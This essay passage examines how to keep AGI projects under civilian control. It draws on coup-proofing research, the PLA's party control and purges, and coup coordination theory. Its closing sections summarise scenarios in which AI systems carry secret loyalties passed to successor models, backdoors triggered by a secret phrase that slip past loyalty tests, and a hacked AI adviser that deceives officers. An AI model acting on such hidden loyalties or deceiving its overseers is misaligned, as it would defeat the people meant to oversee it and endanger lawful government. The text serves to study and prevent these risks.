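A dispute would be hardest to hide with a civilian developer, because two departments would have records of it. A civilian agency would need safeguards against gradually losing custody of the model weights, as the Atomic Energy Commission lost custody of nuclear weapons. A single director with posts in both departments, like the head of Naval Reactors, would bring back some of the dual hat's weaknesses. A private company would be a weaker civilian developer than an agency, because its power to refuse would depend on a contract that the Pentagon could cancel.

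The civilian-developer design is the best of the three for controlling the release of new models. Its main drawback is delay, which matters less for releases than for daily operations. A commander defending a network may need an answer within minutes, but a new version can usually wait a few days for approval. One officer could therefore direct all military use of approved models while a civilian agency decided which versions to approve. A president could overrule the agency, as under the other designs, but more people would already know about the defect.

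An AGI project might still begin with a single head to start quickly, as Cyber Command did in 2010. Congress later required proof that separating the posts would be safe, and the temporary arrangement has lasted sixteen years. For an AGI project, Congress could instead set a date for the shared command to end unless lawmakers voted to renew it.

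## Rival forces as a check: counterbalancing and control of AGI

Many rulers have kept separate armed forces under commanders who distrust each other, so that the forces can resist one another and no single one can seize power. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It is a form of coup-proofing, the steps a regime takes to prevent a military coup. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how three Middle Eastern governments did it. In an AGI project, counterbalancing would mean that no single commander controlled the only powerful system or everything needed to run it.

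### Parallel armies in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, counted 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of which succeeded. Syria was one of the most coup-prone countries in the world until Hafez al-Asad took power in November 1970. Asad was still president in 1999, and Saddam Hussein had by then ruled Iraq for twenty years. Quinlivan found the same five measures in both countries and in Saudi Arabia:

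- Rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives or to members of their own tribe or religious group.
- They built a second armed force alongside the army.
- They ran several security agencies, which watched the army and one another and reported to the ruler separately.
- They trained regular officers well in the technical side of war.
- They found the money for all this, mostly from oil in Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

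The second force has to be large, loyal and close enough to fight disloyal troops around the centers of government, but it does not need to be able to win a civil war against the whole army. It also needs the same kinds of weapons as the army and a chain of command that bypasses the defense ministry. In Saudi Arabia, the regular army is based near the borders. The National Guard, which recruits from tribes loyal to the royal family, has garrisons between the army and the capital.

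Iraq multiplied its security agencies after June 1973, when Nazim Kzar, then the regime's only security chief, nearly overthrew it. The new forces created a need for more forces to watch them. The Republican Guard protected Saddam from the army, and after the 1991 Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect him from the Republican Guard.

A counterweight became the threat in Syria too. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus, the Defense Companies. Asad suspected that Rifaat wanted to succeed him and brought other loyal units into the capital. The two sides faced each other for about a month in early 1984, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. Asad stayed in power because he had more than one parallel force.

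Huntington would have called this subjective control, because it ties armed forces to one ruler. A democracy could copy the separate commands without recruiting from one tribe, but it would need to give the second force another reason to resist a coup.

### How a rival force changes a plot

Technical training helps prevent coups because it teaches officers to estimate risks. As Quinlivan explains, skilled officers who face a parallel force will want several times its strength before they act. They then have to recruit more units, and each attempt to recruit one could expose them.

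As an example with invented numbers, suppose plotters need two battalions to seize an undefended capital and six to seize one with a parallel force. If each battalion they approach has a 10 percent chance of alerting the security services, the parallel force raises the chance of discovery from 19 percent (1 − 0.9²) to 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶). Suppose also that an undiscovered plot succeeds 80 percent of the time without armed resistance and 40 percent with it. The overall chance of success then falls from about 65 percent to 21 percent.

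The resistance probably matters more than the extra recruiting. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, concludes from sixteen case studies that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist. Members of a separate force have this incentive because they expect that new rulers might disband it.

This distinction matters for AGI. A commander whose AI systems could do the work of six battalions would need to recruit few people, so fewer conversations could expose him. He might still face resistance if someone outside his command had a reason and the means to stop him.

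### Preventing attempts and making them fail

De Bruin's evidence is the most detailed on this subject. She used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, memoirs and news stories, to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years, and where it was deployed. De Bruin (2021) points out in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies looked mostly at rulers who stayed in power. Quinlivan's three regimes all survived, so his cases alone cannot show how often the method fails.

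Her main finding is that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. But counterbalancing does not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new counterweight increases the risk of an attempt in the following year. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her 2020 book, reports the direction of these effects but no percentages.

A hypothetical example shows how these effects could combine. Suppose a ruler faces a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and an attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, since nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. The annual risk of overthrow is then 5 percent. If a rival force cuts the success rate to 30 percent, the risk falls to 3 percent. But if creating that force also doubles the chance of an attempt to 20 percent in the first year, the risk that year rises to 6 percent.

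The cause of those extra attempts is uncertain. Officers may resent a new rival and act before it can stop them. But De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect.

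Other researchers get different results with different measures. Jin (2024) reviews several of these studies in *Coup-proofing*. In a 2012 study, Jonathan Powell found no significant link between coups and the number of effective ground forces, but countries with paramilitary forces had fewer attempted and successful coups. To address such disagreements, Jin combines several indicators, including security forces, civilian ministers and purges, into one score for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. Gutmann, who also reviewed De Bruin's book, shares her doubt that counterbalancing prevents coup attempts and wants to see whether her result on coup success holds with other measures.

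*The Myth of Coup-proofing* is more pessimistic than Quinlivan about the Middle East. Coups in the Middle East and North Africa became less frequent between 1950 and 2013, but the article finds that the general risk remained high even for long-serving rulers.

None of this research is about American institutions. De Bruin's book covers only traditional military coups, in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. It does not cover self-coups, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes more power. A president who commands both rival forces could use them together in a self-coup.

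### Costs in war and civil war

Counterbalancing can keep a country's best weapons away from the front. Shortly before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, the Soviet Union gave Egypt and Syria several hundred T-62 tanks each. Egypt put its T-62s in the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave its T-62s to the Republican Guard and two divisions in the rear, so the divisions that opened the Syrian attack had older equipment. The Guard then seems to have lost many of its T-62s in a single attack by two battalions. Separate chains of command also make coordination harder. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later said the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

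Dividing an AGI project would have a similar drawback. Two projects with half the chips each could not train as large a model as one project with all of them. If the government kept its best system at home to monitor the others, it would have a weaker one to use against foreign threats.

A failed coup can also become a civil war. About a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup, according to a project summary by De Bruin. She argues that this is most likely where several independent forces are close to the centers of power, which is where Quinlivan says a parallel force has to be. De Bruin's book compares a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that became a civil war. A leader who fears a coup may also refuse to send his most trusted troops away from the capital, which leaves fewer of them to deal with rebels elsewhere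 (Powell 2017).

A fight between two AGI projects could do great damage even without gunfire, because each might attack the power and communications networks that the other relied on, and civilians rely on those networks too. Giving the rival organization the ability to switch a system off would be safer than giving it a second system that can attack.

### Rival checks inside an AGI project

Counterbalancing could take at least four forms in an AGI project. They differ in whether the rival can physically stop an action or only report it.

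| Design | What it could physically block | What it could only report |
|---|---|---|
| A second project with its own model and computers | Some cyberattacks by the first project, if the second defends the target | Defects or hidden loyalties that it finds when testing the first project's model |
| One custodian for the weights and another for the compute | Use of the model on the project's own computers | Unusual requests, unexplained copies |
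| An independent evaluation body | Nothing, unless the computers run only versions it has approved | Test results, missing records |
| A monitoring model from a different developer | Actions that must pass through it before they reach a network or weapon | Suspicious behavior in the logs |

Dividing control of the model among separate custodians is the closest equivalent to Saudi Arabia's garrisons. For example, the Energy Department could hold the keys that decrypt the weights while another agency controlled the data center's electricity. Either could stop the model without having an equally powerful system of its own. Neither could stop a decrypted copy running on computers elsewhere, so inspectors would have to watch for large data centers outside the project.

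An evaluation body resembles a security agency, and Kzar's coup attempt shows the danger of having only one. If a single organization certified that models had no hidden loyalties, its director could plant a hidden loyalty in a model and then certify that model. Two evaluators with separate access to civilian leaders would make this harder.

A monitoring model from a different developer might detect problems that the first developer's models miss, unless both share a flaw. It would be little use if the commander it monitored could edit its instructions or turn it off, so another organization would have to run it.

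De Bruin's finding about incentives suggests also judging these designs by whether the people in the rival organization would lose something if the first project seized power. The staff of a second laboratory with its own budget and leadership would, but evaluators who hoped to work for the first project might not. A monitoring model would have nothing to lose, so its resistance would depend on its training and on the people who ran it.

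The right check also depends on who the plotter is. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different incentives and opportunities, so different measures work against each. A second laboratory might deter a general from taking over the government, but it would do little to stop an engineer from selling the weights, which access rules would do more to prevent.

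Timing may matter as much as design. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups (2025)* builds on research suggesting that coup-proofing works only if rulers time it well. If a president announced a rival project after the first had built AGI, the first project's commander would know how long his advantage would last. An American commander would be more likely to lobby Congress against the rival, or hire away its best staff, than to attempt a coup. Either response would be easier before the rival was working. Congress could avoid this period of advantage by creating and funding both projects in the same law, before either had a powerful system.

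Evaluators could also provoke a commander. If De Bruin's result for new intelligence services applies to them, creating an evaluation body that could only report might increase resentment without adding any means of resisting the commander. This is a reason to let evaluators control which versions of the model the computers will run, or to pair them with a custodian who can stop the model.

### One national project or several

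Most of these checks could exist within one national project, but a second project would change how much power the first one had. Aschenbrenner expects the leading American companies to merge their efforts. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that such centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

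Forethought gives several reasons why a single AGI project may be harder to check than competing ones. Competing projects have the expertise to recognize misconduct in each other's work and an incentive to expose it. They also compete to sell their systems, so more people get access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best system to itself and would probably be closer to the government. It might also find it easier to build a secret loyalty into a model, because fewer outsiders would know how to look for one.

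The strongest argument for a single project is that each additional one adds another chance that developers will build a system they can't control. If each project had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of three would is about 14 percent. The government could also slow down one project more easily than several. Forethought's analysts put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and concede that a higher estimate could change their conclusion.

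A merger's effect on racing is harder to assess. Several American projects might neglect safety to get ahead of each other, though regulation could restrain them, and they might compete to look more responsible. A merged project could pool their chips and gain a larger lead over China, which would give it more time to pause. But it might be slower and more bureaucratic, and China might respond by centralizing its own work or trying to hold the United States back. A president who had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

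Whether merging projects would reduce the risk of theft depends on how attackers respond. If thieves had a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one project, two equally well-guarded projects would face a combined risk of 9.75 percent. A merged project could also spend more on security and use the government's best protection, but it would be a more attractive target. In this example, merging would reduce the risk unless it nearly doubled the attackers' chance of success. Forethought thinks a single project is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motivation to keep trying. The government could also secure several projects to a common standard.

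The argument about concentrated power is stronger for a project under military command than in Forethought's general case, because the defense secretary would control both the AGI system and the armed forces. But two laboratories that both reported to the secretary would provide little extra protection. By Quinlivan's standard, the second would need a chain of command outside the Pentagon, perhaps in the Energy Department, though both laboratories would still report to the president.

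The government could also combine the two approaches. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the first stage of training and to safety testing, and requiring it to share nearly state-of-the-art models with companies that would adapt and sell them. The government could instead keep several projects but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable system. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project between governments, which might let them watch one another. Forethought calls the series unfinished and does not currently plan to continue it.

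### When a small lead compounds

Rival armies can stay balanced for decades because neither can suddenly become ten times stronger. But one AGI project might pull ahead of its rival, because a better AI system could help it build the next one faster.

Whether a lead grows depends on the rate of progress. If two projects both improve by 20 percent a month, one that starts 10 percent ahead will still be 10 percent ahead a year later. The leader pulls away only if its better system also gives it a higher rate of improvement. In a simple model of this, the monthly growth rate is 10 percent multiplied by the project's current capability. A project that starts at capability *c* then reaches

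*c* ÷ (1 − 0.1*ct*)

after *t* months.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 times |
| 8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
| 9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

The balance looks stable for six months, then collapses within the next three. The numbers are invented, and a real project would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments before it grew this fast. But if progress did accelerate this way, overseers who waited for a large gap would have only weeks to respond.

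Forethought proposes three ways to stop a leading project from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. Outsiders could oversee how the project trains and uses its AI. Governments could also require the project to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Forethought thinks these measures could make the risk very low if governments implemented them well, though the leading project would still be extremely powerful.

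If a military project sells its model weights, each buyer becomes another target for theft, and a system trained with a tenth of the effective compute might be too weak to check the leader. A follower doesn't need to match the leader, just as a parallel force doesn't need to match an army, but nobody knows how far behind the follower could fall and still be useful.

A separate compute custodian could act earlier, by moving chips to the follower whenever the leader's measured advantage passed a limit set in law. The custodian would not need to understand either model, but it would need honest test results and control of the buildings. The rule would slow the country's best system, so a president who feared that China was close behind would have a strong reason to suspend the rule. Congress could require its approval for any suspension, but the leading project would still have an incentive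 to hide its progress to stay below the limit.

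## Party control of the military and of AI in China

China's Communist Party relies less on rival forces to control its army than Saddam Hussein or Hafez al-Asad did. It controls the People's Liberation Army (PLA) mostly through party organizations within the army's units. Most PLA officers are party members, and the PLA pledges allegiance to the Party, while the armies of liberal democracies owe theirs to a constitution (Li 2022). Huntington would have called this subjective control. A Chinese AGI project under military command would probably inherit this system and its weaknesses.

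### The chairman, the commissars and the committees

The Central Military Commission commands the PLA. Xi Jinping chairs it and also leads the Party, and the "chairman responsibility system" gives him the final say on every military question, though he can't exercise all of that authority himself. Saunders's *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges* describes a tacit bargain, sometimes called "conditional compliance", in which the Party leaves military affairs largely to the PLA in return for political loyalty. Until recently Xi mostly respected the PLA's customs, under which each part of the force received its share of promotions and generals who waited their turn got a chance at the top jobs. This is close to Huntington's bargain, except that the officers promise loyalty to one party instead of neutrality.

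Every unit from the company up has a political officer, called a commissar in larger units, who ranks equally with the commander. Party committees make the major decisions. The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* calls the committees and the commissars the two pillars of dual command. Discipline inspectors look for corruption and disloyalty. The commissars and inspectors are also members of the PLA, so the PLA largely polices itself.

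### One order in a brigade

If a headquarters ordered a PLA brigade to use a new AI system to choose artillery targets in an exercise, the brigade's staff would write a plan and the party committee would review it. The commissar would then approve it for the Party, and the commander would give final approval. T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper, describes this sequence. In an American brigade, the commander alone would approve the plan, with advice from lawyers and other staff.

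According to Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, a standing committee of five or six leading members handles the brigade's daily business. The commissar is usually the committee's secretary and the commander its deputy secretary, and both are supposed to accept its vote as final. During the exercise, the commander directs the firing while the commissar looks after morale, discipline and political education. The commissar also reports to the commissar at the next headquarters, which gives the Party a second account of what happened. T2COM and Lim disagree about how much this reporting can hurt a commander. T2COM says the commissar reports on the commander's loyalty but has no specific input into his evaluation, while Lim says the commissar also comments on the commander's performance to his superior.

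In an emergency, the commander may act alone and explain the decision to the Party committee afterward. Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, notes that the definition of an emergency is vague. If an AI system had to choose targets within seconds, nearly every decision could count as an emergency, and the committee would mostly review what had already happened.

Critics say that dual command is slow, makes it unclear who is responsible, and can split a unit into factions. Lim replies that most military decisions are not urgent, that a second opinion can catch mistakes, and that American commanders already accept limits from military lawyers and State Department advisers. His reply is more convincing for a three-month AI training run than for combat.

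Commissars are not very independent of the officers they monitor. Lim cites a study that found five air force commissars had held senior commands before taking the post, and three went on to command the air force. In 1988 the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from its captain in directing a battle against Vietnamese forces. This shared experience helps a commissar understand military work, but it also gives him the same friends and career ambitions as the officers he monitors.

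### The removals of 2025 and 2026

On October 17, 2025, the defense ministry announced that the Party and the military had expelled nine senior officers, including General He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Admiral Miao Hua, who had run the commission's political work. Xinhua's *China expels 9 senior officials, former officials from CPC, military* (2025) gives the official reasons as serious violations of party discipline and suspected crimes involving "exceptionally large amounts of money".

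On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer, and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, accused them of "seriously trampling on" the chairman's ultimate responsibility, in China Daily's (2026) translation. ISDP's *Command without Trust* reads the phrase as a charge of disloyalty to Xi himself. The Party and the military expelled both men on September 21. By then the charges included forming cliques, dishonesty toward the Party, corruption and dereliction of duty, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

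The commission had seven members in 2022. At the end of October 2026, it had two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, whom the Party had just promoted to its Politburo (NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026)). Zhang Shengmin is a career political officer who led the military's discipline inspectors during the purge. The commission therefore has no member who rose by commanding troops.

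Official statements give few details, so outsiders have tried to infer the motives for the purges. In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow (2026) studied the careers of 43 officers whom a Pentagon report lists as purged between 2023 and December 2025. He considers four explanations: a cleanup of one corrupt sector, a fight between factions, Xi's wish to consolidate power, and a campaign to make the whole force ready for war by 2027.

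CNA's *Fall of the 'Fujian clique'* (2025) reports that some analysts emphasize a "Fujian clique" around He and Miao. Wuthnow found that 18 of the 43 had some career connection to He, but only four had served in the army group where the clique supposedly began. Wuthnow favors the readiness explanation because of how the purge spread. Before Xi's June 2024 speech on corruption, 13 of the 15 officers removed came from the missile force or the equipment department. Of the 25 removed afterward, 21 came from elsewhere and 16 were operational commanders.

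Wuthnow thinks consolidating power explains Zhang Youxia's fall better than it explains the other purges. The Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations* argues that Zhang differed with Xi over military development, which also made him a political threat. Career records can't show whether a purge was for readiness or for power, because either motive could remove many of the same people.

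The removals show that Xi has strong control over the military but little trust in its leaders. He dismissed his closest military ally without any publicly known resistance. But he had himself appointed all of the officers purged between 2023 and 2025, after an earlier purge and after rebuilding the monitoring system in 2016. Those he removed included leaders of the political work department and the military courts, who were supposed to catch misconduct. In Feaver's terms, Xi can punish almost anyone but detects misconduct late. He also seems unsure of the replacements. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* reports that many senior posts had acting or unconfirmed holders in August 2026.

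Saunders sees four ways for Xi to tighten control, and doubts that any would fully work. Younger generals might be more obedient, but Xi would still have to choose them from a partly corrupt officer corps. Stricter political monitoring has already failed once. Constant transfers and purges would leave officers too little time to learn their jobs, and might frighten some into trying to remove Xi. Outside monitors, such as the Ministry of State Security, would be more independent, but the PLA has long kept them out. Saunders expects Xi to combine younger generals with modestly stronger monitoring.

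### Who supplies the PLA's AI

In 2015 Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy, and in 2017 the Party created a commission, chaired by Xi, to direct it. The policy links civilian technology and industry to military needs through state money, common technical standards, joint research and military contracts open to civilian companies. It also draws on seven universities with old ties to the arms industry, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

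The PLA's contract notices are some of the best public evidence of who supplies its AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published by Georgetown University's CSET, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The awards went to 1,560 organizations, of which only 338 won more than one contract. State companies and research institutes with defense ties made up 11 of the top 15. The leading state groups include CETC (electronics), CASC (spacecraft) and NORINCO (weapons), according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*.

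Companies that report no state ownership, most of them small and founded after 2010, won 764 contracts. One example is JOUAV, whose drones and software could let a fishing crew track ships beyond the horizon (Defense One, 2025). These companies give the PLA more suppliers to choose from, but they bring the usual problems of contracting. One private supplier won large contracts to install models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the military later barred it from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents. The contract notices behind this count leave out secret purchases, and a company that reports no state ownership may still have state investors.

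Beijing directs the demand for these products more clearly than it directs the companies. PLA requests name specific capabilities, such as gait recognition, deepfake detection and recovery of deleted data. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* suggests that the requests are so explicit because the PLA wants to reach commercial suppliers. A company that responds may simply want the sale. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Chinese law obliges companies to support state objectives and leaves them unable to refuse defense work. That lets the government compel a company when it chooses to, but does not mean that officials plan the company's research.

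None of this is evidence of a central Chinese AGI project. The government promotes AI throughout the economy, and the city of Beijing has supported an institute for general AI since 2020. But some of the clearest statements that AGI is the goal have come from companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also have commercial reasons to build better models. A secret project could exist without appearing in any contract notice, but it would need huge data centers and many of the country's best researchers, which would be hard to hide completely.

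### AI as a help and a threat to the Party

PLA publications have complained for years that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. AI that recommends decisions could help these officers, and T2COM reports that the PLA is studying AI as a way to speed up its command process. AI could also help Beijing detect false reports. Wuthnow cites a *PLA Daily* article about a brigade that had fallen into the habit of "waiting for alerts on Thursdays". Data from its vehicles and radios might have revealed whether it was ready on other days. If officers could falsify the data too, the system would only make their reports look more convincing.

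Faster decisions could also weaken the Party's control of the military. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania described Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human thought. Party committees would not have time to vote on decisions made at that speed. *PLA Daily* has published commentaries arguing that AI should assist commanders, not replace them. The commentaries are about military judgment, but the same rule would also protect the commissar's role.

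The Party would also have trouble checking the models themselves. A commissar can question an officer, read his personnel file and ask his colleagues about him, but these methods would not reveal whether someone had trained a model to favor one general.

### Political work on a model

China's civilian AI rules are a possible starting point for inferring how the PLA would supervise an AGI system politically. Since 2023 the government has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to keep at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. The 2023 rules do not cover a model that an organization builds only for its own use, so a military laboratory would need its own rules.

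The PLA could adapt these tests to measure loyalty. Testers might ask a model to help a general hide troop movements from the Central Military Commission, and fail it if it agreed. A model trained to obey the general only after a secret phrase would still pass. The Party would also have to decide whom the model should obey. The charges against Zhang and Liu emphasized the chairman's personal authority. A model trained to be loyal to Xi himself might not obey his successor.

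A commissar in the laboratory would be a smaller change, since the Party already requires a branch in any company with three or more party members. The laboratory's party committee might approve each large training run, and the commissar could report a dangerous result to Beijing without asking the director. Embedded evaluators in American companies have no comparable way to report to the government. But a commissar without technical training would probably depend on the director's explanations.

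### Compared with the United States

A public dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would be unlikely in China. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* reports that Chinese state-affiliated commentary presented the dispute as confirmation that military-civil fusion gives China an advantage. The commentary has a point about who decides, since a Chinese supplier could hardly keep restrictions that the Party opposed, and the PLA would not have to wait while two courts reached opposite conclusions.

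The American dispute also made useful bad news public, including Amodei's warning that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The director of a Chinese AGI laboratory might keep a similar warning private. If the Jamestown Foundation is right, General Zhang Youxia lost his career partly because he disagreed with Xi about military development. A director who reported that a system needed another year of testing could also seem to be disagreeing with Xi. The commissar would share responsibility for the delay, so he too would have a reason to say the tests had gone well.

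Competence could suffer as well. Wuthnow thinks the Central Military Commission no longer functions as a source of military advice for Xi, and Saunders expects political loyalty to be essential for promotion. The United States has had a milder form of this problem since the dismissals of senior officers in 2025. But former defense secretaries could protest publicly, the Senate voted on General Haugh's successor, and a judge blocked some of the measures against Anthropic. In China, Wuthnow finds no outside check on the PLA's investigations except Xi.

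Nobody in the Chinese system has the lawful authority to check Xi. An American president has similar sole authority over nuclear weapons, but Xi's authority under the chairman responsibility system covers all military affairs. His personal power may not pass to the next chairman. Saunders expects a successor to know less about the military and have fewer allies in it, and thinks the Party might have to give the PLA back some of its autonomy. A general who ran an AGI laboratory would be in a very strong position to bargain for that autonomy.

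## What changes when force no longer needs many people

Xi Jinping could remove his most senior general because other officers kept following Xi's orders. Anyone who wants to use an army, lawfully or not, needs many people to cooperate. An AGI project might have only a few thousand staff, and the AGI it builds could eventually do the work of soldiers and of the officials who supervise them.

### Five assumptions about armies

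Civil-military relations theory grew out of the study of armies, so it takes several facts about them for granted, most importantly that force needs many people. A general who wants to occupy a capital needs drivers, radio operators and infantry, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn someone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators now have to rely on others, and that an automated army and police force could end that reliance. An AGI laboratory also depends on its staff, but would depend on them less as its models took over the research.

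Armies are hard to hide. People notice when a division leaves its barracks, and an ambassador can count the tanks. A large data center is just as visible, but nobody outside can tell whether its computers are being used to design medicines or plan a coup. A copy of the model's weights would be easy to hide because it would fit on a few hard drives.

Military expertise also develops slowly. Becoming a general takes decades, which gives civilians time to judge an officer and the officer time to absorb the norms of the profession. A laboratory can copy a trained model onto thousands of computers within days and replace it with a better one a few months later, but the people who oversee these models learn no faster than before.

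Huntington could separate a military sphere from a civilian one partly because artillery has few civilian uses. A single AGI model could draft tax rules, manage a port and plan an air campaign. Rosa Brooks lists disinformation, financial market manipulation and bioengineered weapons among the new threats. An officer who kept strictly to military matters could still be in charge of a system that had uses in all of these areas.

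Finally, the danger in an AGI project could come from a civilian director, an engineer who can change the training code, or the president, whereas in most of the theory it comes from officers.

### Coups as coordination games

Small groups of soldiers have sometimes overthrown governments. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures from De Bruin that Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites. Large numbers still mattered in these cases, because the plotters succeeded only when thousands of other soldiers, who could have chosen differently, did nothing.

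In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how soldiers make that choice, using 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. The historian Danny Orbach recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their decision. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by choosing what most others choose. He rejects the views that a coup is a battle won by the more skillful side or a kind of election in which officers back the side they agree with.

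A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *s* be a soldier's estimate of the chance that a coup will succeed. Joining a coup that fails costs him 10, because he may go to prison or be shot. Resisting a coup that succeeds costs him 5, and being on the winning side costs nothing. Joining is then safer when

10 × (1 − *s*) < 5 × *s*,

or when *s* is above two-thirds. A soldier who puts the chance at 60 percent will resist, and one who puts it at 70 percent will join. If all the soldiers move from 60 to 70 percent after hearing the same broadcast, the coup will probably succeed, even though none of them likes the plotters any better than before.

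Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain. They seize a broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, describes another method in AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed, and wait for objections. If there are none, each commander has reason to think the others support the coup.

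Doubt can stop a coup in the same way. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, called off an attack on the parliament, and soon gave up.

Orbach finds the theory useful but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data leave out everything before 1950. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied part of the city, and some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whom the army considered divine, ordered the coup put down, and nobody important could support it any longer. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station, but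 President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

Orbach's point about ideology fits into the simplified game. If a soldier's conscience lowers his payoff from betraying the government by 3, he will join only when *s* is above 87 percent. If it lowers his payoff by 5 or more, no broadcast can persuade him to join. Norms like Huntington's protect a government in two ways, because a soldier who holds them is less willing to join a coup, and one who knows that his colleagues hold them will expect a coup to fail.

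AI systems that obeyed one commander would remove most of this uncertainty. A thousand copies of a model would act alike whichever side seemed likely to win, and a plotter could test their obedience beforehand. The plotter would not need to replace the whole army. Davidson argues that 10 percent of a country's military AI systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that military AI must stay out of politics could therefore make a coup easier. Training the systems to resist a coup would remove this weakness, but they would then have to judge for themselves who the lawful government was.

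### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The paper identifies three risk factors.

**AI loyal to an institution's leader.** A leader who has to earn people's support could openly replace them with AI systems that obey him. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robots during a crisis with a rival, when nobody is planning a coup. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander in chief, and developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders.

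**Secret loyalties.** A system could appear to serve its institution while serving someone else. The director of a laboratory might order AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would build it into its successors, until one of them ran military equipment. Suppose this would take thirty engineers today, each with a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reported it would be about 21 percent (0.95³⁰). If AI did most of the work and only three people knew, that chance would rise to about 86 percent.

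A few people might have exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else has, and use it to plan, persuade or break into networks. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce about three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. A president or director who kept a new model private for those months would get better advice than any opponent could.

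The three can reinforce one another. The report describes a hypothetical government project in 2030 whose director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. These systems put a hidden loyalty into every later model, and outside testers cannot find it because their own AI is weaker. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves uses the army's robots to surround the White House.

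In another scenario, which needs no robots, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. The plotters Singh describes needed a radio station for this. A listener who doubted the broadcast could ask a colleague whether it was true, but in this scenario the colleague would have heard the same thing from an adviser he trusted.

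These scenarios illustrate an argument but are not evidence for it. In 2025 the authors said that all three risk factors required AI much more advanced than anything available, and that the deception developers had trained into models was still basic and easy to detect. Detection may improve, since testers can try a model on any input and examine its internal workings. The historical claim that would-be rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation has much better support than any prediction of how soon AI could replace those people.

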